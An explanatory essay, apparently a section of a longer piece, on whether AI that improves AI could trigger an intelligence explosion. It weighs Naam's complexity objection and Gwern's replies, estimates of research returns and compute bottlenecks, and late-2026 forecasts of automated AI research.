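An AI can also spend computation on designing a better AI, which may then get more out of the same computers. In 1965 I. J. Good pointed out that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". A common objection is that each improvement is harder to find than the one before. If the difficulty rises quickly enough, the improvements shrink and intelligence may level off.

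### Naam's example

The science fiction writer Ramez Naam raised this objection in guest posts on another novelist's blog. In *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, Hertling (2014) replied that the answer depends on several quantities nobody knows precisely.

Naam argued that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than their size. In his original post, quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he supposes that the difficulty of designing an intelligence grows as the square of how intelligent it is. An AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design an AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

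The figure probably comes from assuming that designing an AI of intelligence x takes x² units of work, and that an AI of intelligence 2 does two units. Two units are enough to design an AI of intelligence √2, or about 1.41, which is 71% of 2. But by the same rule the team, with an intelligence of 1, needed four units to design its AI, so it must have worked four times as long as the AI. Gwern, the essay's author, makes the simpler objection that an AI could easily copy itself and have a successor 100% as intelligent.

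The updated version of Naam's post, *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, has different figures. If the AI works for as long as the team did, it does eight units of work and designs a successor with an intelligence of √8, or 2.83, 41% more than its own. That successor does 11.3 units and designs an AI with an intelligence of 3.36, a further 19% increase. The series approaches 4, because an AI of intelligence 4 does 16 units of work in that time, just enough to design its equal. Naam concludes that the AI's intelligence could at most double.

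This ceiling depends on the assumptions that every generation has the same time and computers and that each starts from scratch. The table shows what happens without these assumptions.

| AI | Same resources, from scratch | Same resources, building on earlier designs | Resources double each time, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's AI | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First successor | 2.83 | 3.46 | 4 |
| Second successor | 3.36 | 5.08 | 8 |
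| Third successor | 3.67 | 6.80 | 16 |
| Fourth successor | 3.83 | 8.57 | 32 |
| Ceiling | 4 | none | none while resources keep doubling |

An AI that builds on earlier designs has to do only the additional work. Its intelligence then rises by nearly 2 in each generation, so percentage gains shrink but intelligence has no ceiling. If difficulty rose exponentially instead, intelligence would still have no ceiling but would grow only about as fast as the logarithm of time. Naam acknowledged in a second post that his calculations left out new hardware.

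Naam also mentions Intel, which uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors. The time processors took to double in power stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that a feedback loop need not accelerate. But Intel's engineers did not double in number or ability with each new processor, whereas AIs doing research might.

Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, also used complexity theory to argue that AI has limits. He wrote that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers, so people who work on the hardest ones "need never fear for lack of work". Hard problems may never run out, but being hard for computers doesn't make a problem easier for people. Gwern notes that chess and Go, which Myhrvold cites as successes of AI, are computationally hard in the same sense.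 The proofs that AI systems found in October and November 2026 are more direct counterexamples.

### Gwern's replies

*Complexity no Bar to AI* reconstructs in eight steps the general argument that AI will have only small long-term effects. The table summarizes the main premises and Gwern's replies.

| Premise | Reply |
|---|---|
| Most tasks that matter are NP-hard or similar, so agents can solve only small cases | Typical cases are often easy, and approximations are often enough |
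| The best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than the others | Better programs and more computers can make a large difference |
| Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards | Small advantages can decide contests |
| Slightly greater rewards have small long-term consequences | Gains compound |
| If each AI has a small effect, so do all AIs together | An AI can be copied many times |

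NP-hardness is not a general barrier, because an agent can often solve typical cases or settle for approximate solutions. For example, programs can find near-optimal routes and solve many practical satisfiability problems. An agent can also change the problem, as when a warehouse robot that navigates worse than a person follows barcodes on the floor. But designing better AI might still be a problem without good shortcuts.

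The strength of the reply about resources depends on the method. Extra computation greatly increases the size of problem that a method can handle if it takes n² steps on a problem of size n, but barely increases it if the method takes 2ⁿ steps. Nobody knows which case is closer to AI design, so the reply shows only that nobody has proved a limit.

Small advantages can matter greatly, as they do in long chess matches. Gwern also compares the neuron counts of animals, which are about 71 million for a mouse, 760 million for a cat and 86 billion for a human. A cat does not seem eleven times as clever as a mouse, so extra neurons probably bring diminishing returns. Yet humans have reached the moon and driven many other species to extinction, so diminishing returns are compatible with enormous consequences. The comparison is weaker evidence about what even larger brains or computers would achieve,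 partly because humans also owe their success to knowledge accumulated over generations.

The reply that self-improvement compounds is incomplete. An investor's gains earn further gains automatically, but a better AI researcher also faces harder remaining problems. Complexity theory does not settle whether the added ability outweighs the added difficulty, so researchers have to measure it.

Copying is a stronger point, because a human Go champion needs more than 15 years of training, while a trained program can be copied to another computer almost at once. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how many copies could run. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day. Once models match expert researchers and need no more computation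 to run than today's models, OpenAI's computers could therefore do the work of about 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

Gwern is right that any one of these objections would defeat the argument, because the argument needs all its premises. But refuting an argument that AI will have small effects does not prove that the effects will be large.

### What chemists do about difficulty

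Naam's main example of a hard problem is chemistry. Exact calculations are intractable for more than a few electrons, and he says the work required by even the fastest approximations grows as the square of the system's size. Computing power per dollar has increased trillions of times since the 1950s, yet chemistry remains hard. The table shows how much larger a system each kind of method could handle with a trillion times the computation.

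| Growth of work with size N | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| N² | Naam's fastest approximations | 1 million times the size |
| N³ | the faster band-gap method from the first section | 10,000 times the size |
| N⁴ | the more accurate band-gap method | 1,000 times the size |
| N⁷ | coupled cluster, a standard accurate method for small molecules | 52 times the size |
| 2ᴺ | an exact method whose work doubles with each electron | 40 more electrons |

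Difficulty that grows as the square therefore still allows enormous progress. Some methods beat Naam's limit. Since the 1990s, programs that treat atoms as simple charged particles have calculated the forces between them in about N log N steps. Naam is right that the fastest methods are usually the least accurate, as with the band gap.

Sometimes a different approach avoids most of the calculation. Naam lists protein folding among the problems that had occupied researchers for decades. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments could measure them. It learned from roughly 170,000 known structures instead of simulating the folding. Far less data exists on how drugs behave in the body, another of Naam's examples, and learning has so far helped less with that problem.

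We also can't infer from chemistry how quickly AI design gets harder, because intelligence has no natural unit like the number of atoms. Whether difficulty grows as a power or an exponential can depend on the choice of scale. In chess, for example, difficulty that grows as a power of the odds of winning grows exponentially in Elo points.

### When progress speeds up

Economists avoid some of this problem by measuring software efficiency, which doubles when the same computers can do twice as much AI work. The returns to research effort, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles.

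Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, so that doubling software quality also doubles the research workforce. If r = 0.5, quality doubles once for every two doublings of total effort, so each doubling of quality needs four times as much work as the last. Because the workforce only doubles, each doubling of quality takes twice as long as the last. If r = 1.5, each doubling needs only 1.59 times as much work as the last, so it takes 79% as long. In the table, the first doubling is assumed to take a year.

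| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 9.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 16 years | 12 months | 4.8 months |
| First five doublings together | 31 years | 5 years | 3.3 years |
| First ten doublings together | 1,023 years | 10 years | 4.4 years |

Naam's rule corresponds to r = 0.5 if each AI builds on earlier designs. Quality then rises by the same amount each year, so improvement never stops, but each year's gain soon becomes a small percentage of the existing quality. Progress can be faster even with r below 1 if the number of computers or human researchers keeps growing, as it has so far.

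For r = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in less than five years, which is impossible. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time per generation shrinks towards zero, however large the improvements become. In the table's example, the seventh doubling takes three months, and Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can already take that long. Later doublings would have to come from shorter runs, improvements to an existing model, or larger improvements in each generation.

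Returns should also fall as software approaches physical limits, although even a temporary acceleration could change a great deal. In one calculation, Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, assumes that r starts at 1.7 and falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. It would then drop below 1 after about four such improvements, a gain of roughly 13,000-fold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that software gains could reach 100,000-fold, but that diminishing returns could end the acceleration earlier.

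### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers to represent research effort and compared it with estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient. Chan and colleagues, who rely on this work, report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values both below and above 1, so progress there could either slow down or accelerate.

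Using averages from the three fields, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. One of the averages implies that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace of progress by 2.6. Economists usually assume that the pace at most doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If the pace doubles and r stays the same, the calculation gives about 23 months.

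The data have larger problems. A count of papers on language misses work from other fields that language models use, such as computer vision. Computing power also grew rapidly in the same period, so some of the apparent return to research may be a return to larger computers, which would make the estimates of r too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's first stage of training, which would make them too low.

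Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of research input based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. In logarithmic units, computing grew by about 1.3 a year and staff by 0.85. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, research input grew by about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew by about 1.1, so r was about 0.96, close to the threshold. But this measure counts growth in computing as research input, and a software-driven explosion would have to continue without that growth.

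An r based on efficiency may not be enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people. More efficient software allows more AI workers to run, but they cannot speed up the human tasks. In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI also takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough.

### Do more researchers need more computers?

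AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If a million AI researchers have to share the same computers, most of them may spend their time waiting for results. Ho and Whitfill illustrate the possible effect with a common economic formula, in which researchers can partly make up for a shortage of computers, but adding researchers alone is only a third as effective as adding both. Dividing their estimates of r by three puts all of them below 1.

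Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on how four AI companies divided their spending between people and computing from 2014 to 2024 to measure the elasticity of substitution. This is how readily companies replace one with the other as prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce computing well enough for progress to accelerate, provided that ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, scarce computing eventually holds back progress however many researchers there are.

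Their basic model gave an elasticity of 2.58. A second model assumed that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and it gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. Both models used the same 27 observations, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether small experiments are good enough.

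The data are not enough to answer this question. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. The number of large experiments a company could run was therefore constant by assumption.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* replies that better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same computers. This holds for experiments of a fixed size. But if experiments must grow with the largest models, developers may use the saved computation to train larger models, and the number of large experiments stays the same. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from much smaller ones, which favours Forethought's view, but nobody knows how many important discoveries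 appear only at full scale.

AI could speed up software progress greatly even if there is a strict limit on the pace. Under one formula in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. At that maximum pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much progress they make. This would measure the bottleneck more directly than company accounts can. The most important experiments would be expensive, because checking whether a discovery works at the largest scale takes a training run of that size.

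### The forecasts of November 2026

AI already does much of the work at leading AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the capability score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points per year until October 2025 and by about 29 per year afterwards. METR estimated that progress had become 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, but the public report omits the evidence.

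METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. The same calculation gives a factor of 1.08 for METR's lowest value and 2.5 for its highest.

Lifland and colleagues work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman researcher:

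| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The group's main model, limited to scenarios with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several methods rely on figures from the same company. The group's model had also failed to predict the speedup. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. Even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. That failure is a good reason both to take the new evidence seriously and to doubt precise dates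 from the same model.

A speedup of 1.7 also doesn't show that r is above 1. AI could speed up research by taking over routine work and then make little further difference. Chan and colleagues judged in September that the gains had not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, though newer systems were probably approaching it. The evidence would be stronger if the pace of research kept rising while the number of computers and human researchers stayed the same.

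### From better AI to better outcomes

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society through people and institutions that had to learn to use them.

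They also doubt that current tests show how close AI is to automating research. Most tests use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between these tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. An earlier automated system did produce a paper that passed review at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

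How much this gap slows self-improvement depends on what AI research mostly consists of. A program can quickly measure whether a change makes training cheaper, so AI can try thousands of changes and keep the best. Decisions about which questions are worth a large experiment are harder to check. If progress depends mainly on such decisions, faster work on easily checked tasks will help less than the forecasts assume.

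In medicine, the delay comes after the research. Suppose that finding a new drug takes four years and testing it on patients takes eight. An AI that found the drug instantly would reduce the total from 12 years to eight, and an even better AI would save no more time. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to study whether computer simulations and changes to regulation could safely shorten the testing. If these changes cut testing to four years, patients would get the drug four years sooner, and faster computers would again be useful, for running better simulations.
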